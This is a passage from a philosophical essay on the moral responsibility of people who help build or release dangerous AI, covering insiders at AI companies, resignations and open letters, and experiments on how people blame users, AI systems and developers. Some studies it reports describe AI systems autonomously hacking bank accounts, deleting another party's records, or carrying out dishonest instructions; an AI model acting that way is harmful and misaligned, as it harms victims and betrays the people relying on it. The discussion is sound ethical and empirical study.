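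Neither side has good measurements, but it may help to ask whether the company would pay for the work if it cared only about profit. If so, the work is probably useful to the product, and a safety-minded researcher adds less by doing it. Research that doesn't help sell anything is a better reason to join, though a company under pressure is also likely to cut it.

One commenter replied to Ellen's charge of lending the company credit that if worried people stay away, the company will still advertise its concern for safety but have less able staff. This may be true of each applicant taken separately, but Ellen answers that we should consider what would happen if a whole community stopped recommending these jobs and said why. *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* calls for a similar step. The head of the job board replied that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to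 existential safety, but that listing a job doesn't endorse the employer. The distinction is fair, but an applicant may easily miss it when the board calls its jobs "handpicked".

### Do insiders overrate their influence?

Critics say that when people join a company to change it, the company usually changes them instead. Colleagues can't all influence one another more than they are influenced in return, so if nearly every worried employee expects to do so, many are wrong. The company also chooses whom to hire and promote, and it pays employees well to stay.

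Some people join or stay hoping to sound the alarm when it matters. But a company can restrict its most sensitive information to a few senior people, and an employee who goes public can probably do so only once. She may therefore keep waiting for clearer evidence until it is too late.

OpenAI's history gives some support to both sides. The company publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligence. In spring 2024 several senior safety staff left, complaining of a lack of support, and the team reportedly never got the access it had expected. OpenAI then dissolved it. But when the board dismissed Sam Altman the previous autumn, employees threatened to leave, and he soon returned as chief executive. So even senior people may have little influence individually, while the staff together can overturn a board decision. It is less clear that they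 would take the same risk to delay a model.

### Joe Carlsmith's decision

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he was leaving a large charitable funder to work for an AI company. He wrote that AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He also thought there was a serious chance that Anthropic would play an important part in this, and that everyone who works there should face that possibility.

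His job was to help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's model, Claude, should behave. He thought that he was unusually well suited to the work, that such documents might matter in unforeseen ways, and that he would learn how AI companies really work. He also thought that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because it can study the most capable models, share evidence of danger and support regulation. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic, though he noted that we should also consider what its staff would otherwise be doing.

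He did not think his decision depended on whether the company does more good than harm. Someone who joins a harmful institution should expect, by default, to add to the harm, but her particular work there may still be good.

Carlsmith gave several reasons against going:

- Most of the risk of a takeover by AI may come from systems that disobey the document, however well he writes it.
- People who want to restrain AI development may be more effective outside the companies.
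- Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety.
- His salary, shares and colleagues might distort his views, and the public might take his move as an endorsement.

One reader thought the essay fully justified not working at Anthropic and ignored the option of campaigning for an international treaty. Another replied that Carlsmith disagreed about which considerations were stronger. A reader of the version on another forum, also called *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, asked why he was comfortable taking shares. Someone who may have to say that a system is unsafe shouldn't lose a fortune by saying so. This seems the best of the criticisms, because he could have avoided the problem and still taken the job. Carlsmith answered that he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably afford to leave or see the shares lose value.

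He makes a reasonable case that he meets one condition for a lesser-evil defence, that he might reduce the danger. It is harder to judge whether he meets another, that he had no better alternative. He says much of his own uncertainty comes from this question, but he does not explain his thinking about it. He deserves credit for being so open about the danger. But he concedes that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else may build it anyway, so the strength of his defence of Anthropic depends on that argument.

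### Leaving

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, began working on the atomic bomb in Britain because he feared that Germany would build one first and thought the Allies needed their own to deter Hitler from using it. In early 1944 he joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos, and that March he heard its head, General Leslie Groves, say that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Russians. Rotblat left after it became clear, by the end of the year, that Germany had no bomb and his reason for joining no longer applied.

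Many of Rotblat's colleagues had joined for the same reason, but they stayed. He later wrote that most of them were content to let others decide how to use their work, and that some who shared his doubts were worried about their careers. Someone who joins an AI company to reduce the danger should therefore decide beforehand what would make her leave, and tell a friend outside the company, because by the time it happens she may have found other reasons to stay.

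Rotblat's departure didn't delay the bomb. He had also agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so they could hardly follow his example.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic much more publicly. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from a huge amount of data. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he resigned after four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He told her that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its rivals, but that people under pressure to race have to cut corners. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify going faster.

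Coxon seems to have exposed no secret misconduct, though Mills's headline calls him a whistleblower. He repeated in public what many of his colleagues were saying in private. He still owns shares in OpenAI. His sacrifice makes it easier to believe that he meant what he said, but it doesn't make his argument stronger.

Coxon may have been right to leave and Carlsmith right to join. Pretraining is close to the work that 80,000 Hours thinks speeds up AI the most, whereas a document about a model's character is at least aimed at making it safer.

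### Staying and speaking, or staying silent

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Nolan, they asked for tools to slow automated AI development. The signatories included senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and many people like them have kept building the systems they are worried about.

Employees who sign a letter calling for a slowdown while continuing their work aren't necessarily hypocritical. A Newfoundland fisherman could have voted for a limit on everyone's catch and kept fishing until it applied, since stopping alone would not have saved the cod. But this excuse gets weaker as more people sign. One engineer can't slow a company down by refusing to train a larger model, but several hundred might. If they could act together and only write a letter, they have done less than they could.

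The letter may have had some effect, since OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to these concerns, according to Nolan. But OpenAI also began training a much more powerful model on 28 August. According to a New York Times report republished by The Irish Times, some employees joked about having lost count of the open letters they had signed. The report also describes a new group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which wants to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. One of its founders, Pamela Mishkin, advised people who don't resign to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". That is better advice than just telling them to speak up, because a company can ignore its employees' opinions more easily than their refusal to do a particular job.

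In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 Manhattan Project colleagues in Chicago signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused detailed public terms of surrender. The petition never reached President Truman. Unlike Rotblat, the signatories were still helping the project, but they tried to prevent a use they thought was wrong, which counts in their favour even though they failed.

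Other employees say nothing in public. When Coxon resigned, one of his colleagues wrote that he had taken "the group chat public", according to The Irish Times. Silence is not as bad as telling people that a dangerous system is safe, but it can have a similar effect. If a thousand people at a company are frightened and none of them says so, politicians and voters will reasonably conclude there is little to worry about.

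An employee can sometimes justify her silence. Someone close to fixing a serious security flaw may do more good by finishing that work than by writing a post that gets her fired. But an employee who keeps quiet to protect her influence should be able to say what she has done with it, and if she can't think of anything after two years, she is probably keeping quiet to protect her job.

Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reports that Coxon ended his announcement by asking researchers whether they should keep their heads down because it was all happening anyway, or use the moment to demand different conditions. Researchers can demand different conditions without resigning, although threatening to resign makes the demand more credible.

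### Does leaving end a person's responsibility?

Leaving prevents further contributions but doesn't undo earlier ones. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* discusses someone who helps to plan a robbery and then backs out. He isn't one of the robbers, but he is still complicit because the others use his plan. An engineer who resigns a week before a release is in a similar position if her code is in the model.

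Criminal courts also expect an accomplice to do more than leave. In *R v Becerra* (1975), Becerra gave another burglar a knife to use if anyone interrupted them. When a tenant came downstairs, Becerra said "let's go" and climbed out of a window, and the other burglar killed the tenant. The Court of Appeal held that Becerra had not done enough to withdraw. Under the Model Penal Code, an accomplice can escape liability if, before the crime, he undoes all the effect of his help, warns the police in time or otherwise makes a proper effort to prevent the crime.

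An engineer can rarely undo the effect of her work, since her colleagues have the code and know how it works. So a public warning like Coxon's does more than a quiet resignation to reduce her responsibility for what happens next. The warning can't reduce her blame for earlier work if she knew at the time how dangerous that work was. If she learned of the danger only later and left promptly, she may have little to be blamed for.

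Leaving can also be wrong. The last person in a company who understands a model's faults may be able to stop its release, and if she resigns to avoid complicity, other people may be harmed as a result. Someone who accepted responsibility for a safeguard should at least make sure that a competent person takes over, or that everyone who relies on the safeguard knows that nobody has taken over.

### What helpers owe afterwards

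Once the model is out and the helper's part in it is over, she has a stronger duty than a bystander to reduce the harm if she still can, as with the poisoned teapot. She has this duty even if it was right for her to take part, just as I owe you an apology for missing lunch even if I was right to miss it.

Her knowledge is often the most useful thing she can offer. Outsiders may not know which tests a model failed, or that a deadline cut the testing short. Companies have sometimes discouraged employees from telling them. According to 80,000 Hours, before May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements that stopped them from criticising it or even mentioning the agreements. Carlsmith notes that Anthropic also used secret agreements of this kind but has since abandoned them. Promises to keep trade secrets deserve some respect, unlike promises to hide a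 risk of mass death. California's law on frontier models now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities.

However, she shouldn't publish everything. If she knows how to make a model help with a pathogen, a detailed public account could help a murderer. She should first tell those who can act on it, such as the developer, a regulator or the companies that make synthetic DNA, and warn the public without including the instructions.

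Repair is easier for the Deployer, who can switch off the agent, than for the Publisher, who can't recall the weights. Deleting the official copy only makes the weights a little harder to find, and a safer version won't help much because someone who wants a pathogen will keep the old one. The Publisher can still describe exactly what the model can do, pay for vaccines and better detection of outbreaks, and hold back the next model. These duties last as long as the old weights remain dangerous, which could be many years. If people have already died, the Publisher also owes their families an honest account and compensation.

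What each helper owes depends on what she contributed and what she can do now. An engineer may know a lot about the model's weaknesses but have little money, while an early investor probably has a lot of money but knows little about the weaknesses. Someone who has grown rich from work he now considers reckless has a good reason to spend some of the money on reducing the danger. Selling his shares would also help, since he gains from the company's success as long as he owns them.

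Finally, helpers should support limits on what they helped to create. Rotblat moved into medical physics after the war, and in 1955 he published evidence that an American hydrogen bomb test had produced far more fallout than officials admitted. He also helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and he and the conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon has called for AI companies to coordinate and suggested that even a temporary pause in improving their models might be necessary.

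People who said that the race left them no choice have a special reason to support limits that bind every company, because such limits would give them the choice they say they lacked. If an executive blames competition for his speed but pays lobbyists to defeat a law that would slow his rivals just as much, he can't still use competition as his defence.

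## How do people judge those who enable harm?

Philosophers often support claims about helpers by appealing to what most of us would say about a case. Psychologists and economists have tested what people actually say about someone who contributes to a harm from a distance, and how people behave in that position themselves. The most recent experiments are about AI.

### Blaming the user, the AI and the developer

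Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments with British and American participants. All participants read a story in which an AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts and causes millions of dollars in losses. They rated each party separately, from 0 to 100, on how much it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. Participants did not have to divide blame among the parties, so they could blame all of them heavily or none at all.

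In one experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions of a story about a man using an AI. In the first, he tells the AI to break into a bank. In the second, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides to hack accounts. In the third, he says only that he wants funds for a political campaign, and the AI decides for itself that money would bring it influence.

A later experiment with 159 people added a developer to the first two stories. In one, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the other, the developer had not tested enough to find the problem, and the user had left the AI unsupervised to go shopping. The table gives the average blame.

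| Story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 87 | 47 | not in story |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | not in story |
| AI chooses both the aim and the hack | 49 | 73 | not in story |
| User orders the hack, developer ignored test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack, developer tested too little | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Participants mostly blamed whoever chose the crime. The user's score fell from 87 to 50 when the AI chose the means, but it fell no further when the AI also chose the aim. The user in the third story had only talked about his plans, so 49 seems high. Some participants may have picked the middle of the scale because they were unsure. If so, the differences between scores are more informative than the scores themselves.

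Participants blamed the developer heavily in both stories, and the difference between the scores (78 and 82) was not statistically significant. This is surprising, because a developer that ignores a known danger for profit looks reckless, while one that tests too little may only be negligent. Participants also thought the developer that ignored the danger was better able to foresee the harm (81 against 62).

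However, the two stories also differ in who else is involved. The developer who ignored the results appears with a criminal, while the developer who tested too little appears with a man who asked for nothing illegal. If knowing about the danger raises a developer's blame and a criminal's free choice lowers it, as Hart and Honoré would expect, the two effects could have cancelled out. Testing this would require changing only what the developer knew.

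Adding the developer lowered blame from 50 to 36 for the user who only asked for money, but did not lower it for the user who ordered the hack. Carro and Lagnado conclude that a developer's presence reduces the blame placed on a human user but not on the AI. The evidence for this contrast is weak. The user's drop was barely significant, the AI's score also fell a little, and the two drops did not reliably differ.

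Participants also estimated how likely the hack would have been without each party. For the user who ordered it, the average estimate was 24 out of 100 when the story had no developer and 59 when it had one, but the blame he received hardly changed. Carro and Lagnado weren't testing the replacement excuse, but their participants seem to have given it little weight.

In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. Participants gave a person who hacked the bank on an AI's instructions a blame score of 87, compared with 47 for an AI that did so on a person's instructions. They apparently expected a person to refuse, and treated an obedient AI more like a tool.

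The last experiment divided the AI into a language model that made the plan and a second program that carried it out. When the AI chose to hack, the two parts scored 70 and 79, and the user's score fell from 50 to 28. This drop seems hard to justify, since he had made exactly the same request. A company might be able to reduce the blame people assign to its customers, and possibly to itself, just by describing its product as a collection of parts.

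### When jurors can't blame the AI

A court can't order an AI system to pay damages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the blame people would otherwise give it. In their study, 199 American graduates, acting as mock jurors, each judged two of four invented lawsuits. In one, a restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website, and the system deletes the records of a neighbour's shop that uses the same server. The neighbour had ignored advice to back up his files.

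The jurors first divided 100 points of legal fault among the victim, the user, the company that made and ran the AI, and the AI itself. Then they learned that an AI is not a legal person, and divided the points again without it. In the first round, about 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one case.

Three jurors started with the same verdict, each giving 10 points to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI.

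- One juror gave all of the AI's points to the company, which ended up with 55.
- Another raised everyone's share in proportion, to 12 for the victim, 47 for the company and 41 for the user.
- The third gave 25 to the victim, 30 to the company and 45 to the user, so the company had less fault than before.

If we think the company should take on the AI's whole share of the blame, some of that share went to the wrong party in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%). It went to the user alone in 31 verdicts, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. If we count only verdicts in which the user or victim got more than a proportional share, the figure is 26 of 95 (27%).

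The lower figure measures favouritism better, since a juror who scales up every share isn't trying to protect the company. The higher figure matters more to victims, who may lose compensation as their own share of the fault rises, but it includes some verdicts that look reasonable. Nguyen and colleagues wrote two of the four cases so that the company did nothing to cause the harm, and about a quarter of the verdicts that blamed the AI came from those two. Jurors in those cases had good reason not to move the AI's share of the fault to the company. One juror moved it anyway, writing, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

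The method also makes people treat blame as a fixed total to be divided, a view Zimmerman rejects. When the AI was removed, jurors had to reassign its points, even if they thought nobody else had become guiltier. Carro and Lagnado's participants didn't have to reach a fixed total, so the two studies don't measure quite the same thing.

At the end, some jurors learned about rules under which a small change in fault could greatly change who paid. Only 10 of their 258 verdicts then crossed the threshold that changed who paid, compared with 3 of 131 from jurors who had not heard of these rules. One juror raised the company's share of fault from 10% to 51%, exactly enough to make it liable for everything the victim could recover, and justified this by assuming the company had made a promise that the case never mentioned. Most jurors did not distort the facts like this, at least when no real money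 was at stake.

### Harm through another person

Experimenters studied how people judge indirect harm long before they asked about AI systems. In one story from *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (2009), by Neeru Paharia and colleagues, a large drug company makes a cancer drug that earns it very little. Some participants read that the company raised the price from $3 to $9 a pill. Others read that it sold the rights to a smaller company, which raised the price to $15 to recover its costs.

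In one version, a large company raised the price itself. In the other, it acted through someone else, and patients paid even more. People who read only one version judged the company more harshly for raising the price itself, but people who could compare both versions judged it more harshly for acting through someone else.

In further experiments, Paharia and colleagues found that when people judged a single story, believing that the company knew less or had less control did not fully explain their leniency toward indirect harm. When people compared stories, they excused indirect harm only to the extent that it suggested that the company had less knowledge or control. Drawing attention to the company's possible motives for using an intermediary also made people less lenient.

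Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher tested whether people exploit this leniency in *Shifting the Blame* (2012). They put volunteers in groups of four, where one member could either give everyone five points or give nine each to herself and a second player and one each to the other two. She could also pass the decision to the second player, who stood to gain just as much from the unequal split. In some sessions, one of the two players who would lose from that split could pay to reduce other people's earnings.

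The victims mostly punished whoever made the final choice, so someone who delegated the decision and still got her nine points avoided much of the punishment. People soon recognized this advantage, and about 55% delegated when they could be punished, compared with about 17% when they couldn't.

Bartling and Fischbacher offer a rule that makes the victims' behaviour look more sensible, even though the delegator clearly seems to avoid blame she deserves. The rule measures a person's responsibility by how much her decision raised the probability of the unfair result. Suppose (with invented numbers) an unfair split has a 50% chance at the start and a 60% chance once the first player delegates. She has added ten percentage points, and the second player adds 40 by choosing the unfair split. The rule predicted punishment better than rules based only on results or intentions.

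This measure would be a poor guide to our cases, though. If thousands of strangers try to make a pathogen with the Publisher's model, it may be practically certain from the day of the release that one of them will succeed. The measure would then make the Publisher responsible for almost everything and the murderer for almost nothing. It works for four players but not for a crowd, because in a crowd one person's crime may hardly change the chance that somebody commits it.

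### When one person's refusal may not matter

People can be more willing to cause harm when they decide in a group, even if nobody gives orders. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech had some participants decide alone whether to take ten euros and have a mouse gassed, or refuse the money and save it. The mice were real surplus animals that laboratories would otherwise have killed. Other participants decided in groups of eight, and if even one member agreed to the killing, eight mice died.

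A little under half of those deciding alone agreed, compared with nearly 60% of those in groups. The researchers found a similar effect when the choice was about money for a charity, and people's beliefs about whether their own decision would matter explained much of it.

If each of the other seven had a 45% chance of agreeing, one person's refusal had only about a 1.5% chance of saving the mice. Someone who cared only about the result would almost certainly have taken the money, yet around 40% refused it. Many of them presumably did not want to be among the people who agreed to the killing, which is close to what Williams says about George. Those who did agree may not have thought they were right to. The experiment measured what people did when they had a tempting excuse, but it did not measure how far they would have accepted the same excuse from someone else.

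### Giving dishonest work to an AI

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, by Nils Köbis and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025), reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, a person sees a die roll and earns more for reporting a higher number. About 95% of people were honest when they made the report themselves, compared with about 75% when they gave a machine an explicit rule for what to report after each roll.

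Other participants set a dial between accuracy and profit, and between 12% and 16% of them chose full honesty. The dial let them get the machine to cheat without telling it to lie, which apparently made them feel much less guilty.

The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language, some for human assistants and some for large language models. People did not consistently request more cheating from the models than from the human assistants. But the models carried out completely dishonest instructions far more often than the human assistants did. Specific warnings against cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their behavior is weak evidence about current ones. The finding about the dial is less likely to go out of date because it concerns people.

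This also affects how we should judge whoever designs the dial. The participants' reluctance to order a lie was a barrier to cheating, and the dial's design removed that barrier. A developer that lets customers get a harmful result without asking for it has therefore done more than supply a tool to people who already meant to misuse it. A developer that knows how customers respond to vague goals can also foresee more of the misuse.

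### How developers see their part

Developers tend to see their own responsibility differently from how participants in these experiments saw it. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. Many did not think it was within their power or part of their job to answer the questions in responsible AI guidelines. They built one module of a larger system and thought such questions were for whoever worked on it before or after them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises the finding as developers taking responsibility only for the components under their direct control.

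This is partly reasonable, because an engineer who improves a general method for recognising images can't inspect every product that will use it. But if everyone in the chain reasons this way, nobody examines the finished system, and its dangers may come from how the parts work together.

Tricia Griffin, a lecturer in ethics at Maastricht University, and two colleagues interviewed 40 developers in 2022. Seventeen said their occupation was neither ethical nor unethical, and several described the technology as a tool that is good or bad depending on how it is used. Most thought they and their colleagues meant well. Yet they also described deciding for themselves how to trade fairness against safety, or which data to throw away. Griffin and her colleagues concluded that developers often make moral decisions without recognising them as moral, because the decisions look technical.

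The interviewers also asked whether a developer could pause a project or withdraw part of a product to investigate a possible harm. Seventeen said they could, 13 said they could only raise the matter with a manager, and seven said they could not; the other three were not asked. Three said they would step in even without permission. These answers suggest that developers don't simply do as they are told, though it is easier to claim such authority in an interview than to use it a week before a launch. The sample also probably overrepresented people interested in ethics. The interviews ended just before ChatGPT appeared, so they took place before the current public argument about the dangers of AI.

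Smaller studies have had similar findings. Developers interviewed for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) said they were committed to preventing harm but placed the main responsibility on users. One who worked on healthcare felt directly responsible for some users' well-being, which suggests that developers feel more responsible when they can picture the people at risk. *Algorithmic Accountability as a Virtue or a Mechanism?* (2025), a study of 17 developers, found that those who judged actions by their consequences typically saw accountability as a way to ensure quality.

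Griffin later told her university, Maastricht, in *AI's moral architects* that contributing only a small piece of a system gives developers plausible deniability and makes it easier to go along. She does not think developers are villains. Many saw the moral side of their work but lacked colleagues who could help them think about it. She believes that a society that never asks developers to explain their choices discourages them from taking themselves seriously as moral agents.

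Griffin, Green and Welie examined developers' excuses in *Excuses, excuses* (2025), drawing on existing studies of developers and on Thompson's and Nissenbaum's work on many hands. According to Devdiscourse's *‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame* (2025), they identify four:

- Intentionality: developers say they answer only for the uses they intended. The reply is that anyone who foresees misuse should at least design against it.
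- Ignorance: developers say that nobody can predict how people will use a system. The reply is that those who choose and prepare the data are in the best position to predict it.
- Compulsion: developers say that their employer made them do it. The reply is that they often have discretion over how a model works.
- Inevitability: developers say that some harm is an unavoidable part of progress. The reply is that if they expect harm, they have all the more reason to reduce it.

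Some developers have better excuses than others. Seventeen of the 40 people interviewed could have stopped a project, so they can't easily plead compulsion, but the seven who could do nothing have a better case. Ignorance is a better excuse for some harms than for others, since preparing the data may reveal that a model will treat one group of people unfairly but won't necessarily reveal that a stranger will use it to make a weapon. A developer who did nothing to limit an expected harm can't excuse it as inevitable. One who took every reasonable precaution can still say that a few accidents were unavoidable, but she needs a justification for going ahead, which the benefits might provide.

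### Bias or a real difference?

Experiments can show how people judge a helper, but not whether the helper deserves blame. Most people have been wrong about moral questions before, as they were about slavery. But philosophers use intuitions about cases as evidence, so it matters where those intuitions come from. If an intuition changes when nothing morally important has changed, we have a reason to trust it less.

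On one reading, these studies reveal a bias towards excusing indirect harm. We notice the person who directly causes the harm and overlook those who enabled it unless someone draws our attention to them. This would explain why participants in the drug company experiment changed their minds when they saw both stories. It also fits the finding that the user got less blame when the same AI had two parts. And people have an obvious interest in a principle that lets them profit from harm that someone else carries out. If this reading is right, we should be suspicious of our first impression that the Publisher did something much less serious than the murderer.

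On the other reading, it is sensible to be more lenient towards someone who acts through another person until we hear the details. Such a helper usually knows less about what will happen and has less control over it, and the other person could have refused. When the details count against a helper, people do respond to them. They gave developers who ignored or neglected safety tests about 80 points out of 100, even when a malicious user had ordered the crime. If people had a general bias in favour of distant helpers, we would expect those scores to be lower.

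Both readings can be partly true. Paharia and colleagues' results suggest that our quick judgments excuse too much, while our more careful judgments excuse a helper only for what she didn't know or couldn't control. By that standard, the Engineer would have a fair excuse if her laboratory hid the test results from her, but the Publisher would have no excuse for dangers the laboratory had already found.

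This conclusion assumes that people judge better when they compare cases, which a defender of the distinction between doing and enabling could dispute. Prices of $9 and $15 are easy to compare side by side, which may lead people to overlook who set them. The studies also provide little evidence about some of the differences philosophers care about most. For example, none tests whether it matters who owned a barrier that someone removed. None involves thousands of deaths either, and people may well judge an engineered pandemic by different standards than a hacked bank.

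The gap between developers' and outsiders' judgments is harder to justify by a real moral difference. The developers interviewed placed much of the responsibility on users, while participants with nothing at stake blamed an invented developer far more than the user who had only asked for money. The comparison isn't exact, since the invented developers had clearly done something wrong and most of those interviewed had not. But developers who think responsibility lies with the next person in the chain should check whether anyone uninvolved agrees.

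Even if acting through someone else is sometimes a good excuse, it matters why a person did so. The volunteers who delegated only when somebody could punish them gave up control willingly, because they expected to be blamed less and still hoped to get their nine points. A laboratory that hands a dangerous model to a partner for the same reason is like someone who avoids asking questions so that he can later say he didn't know.
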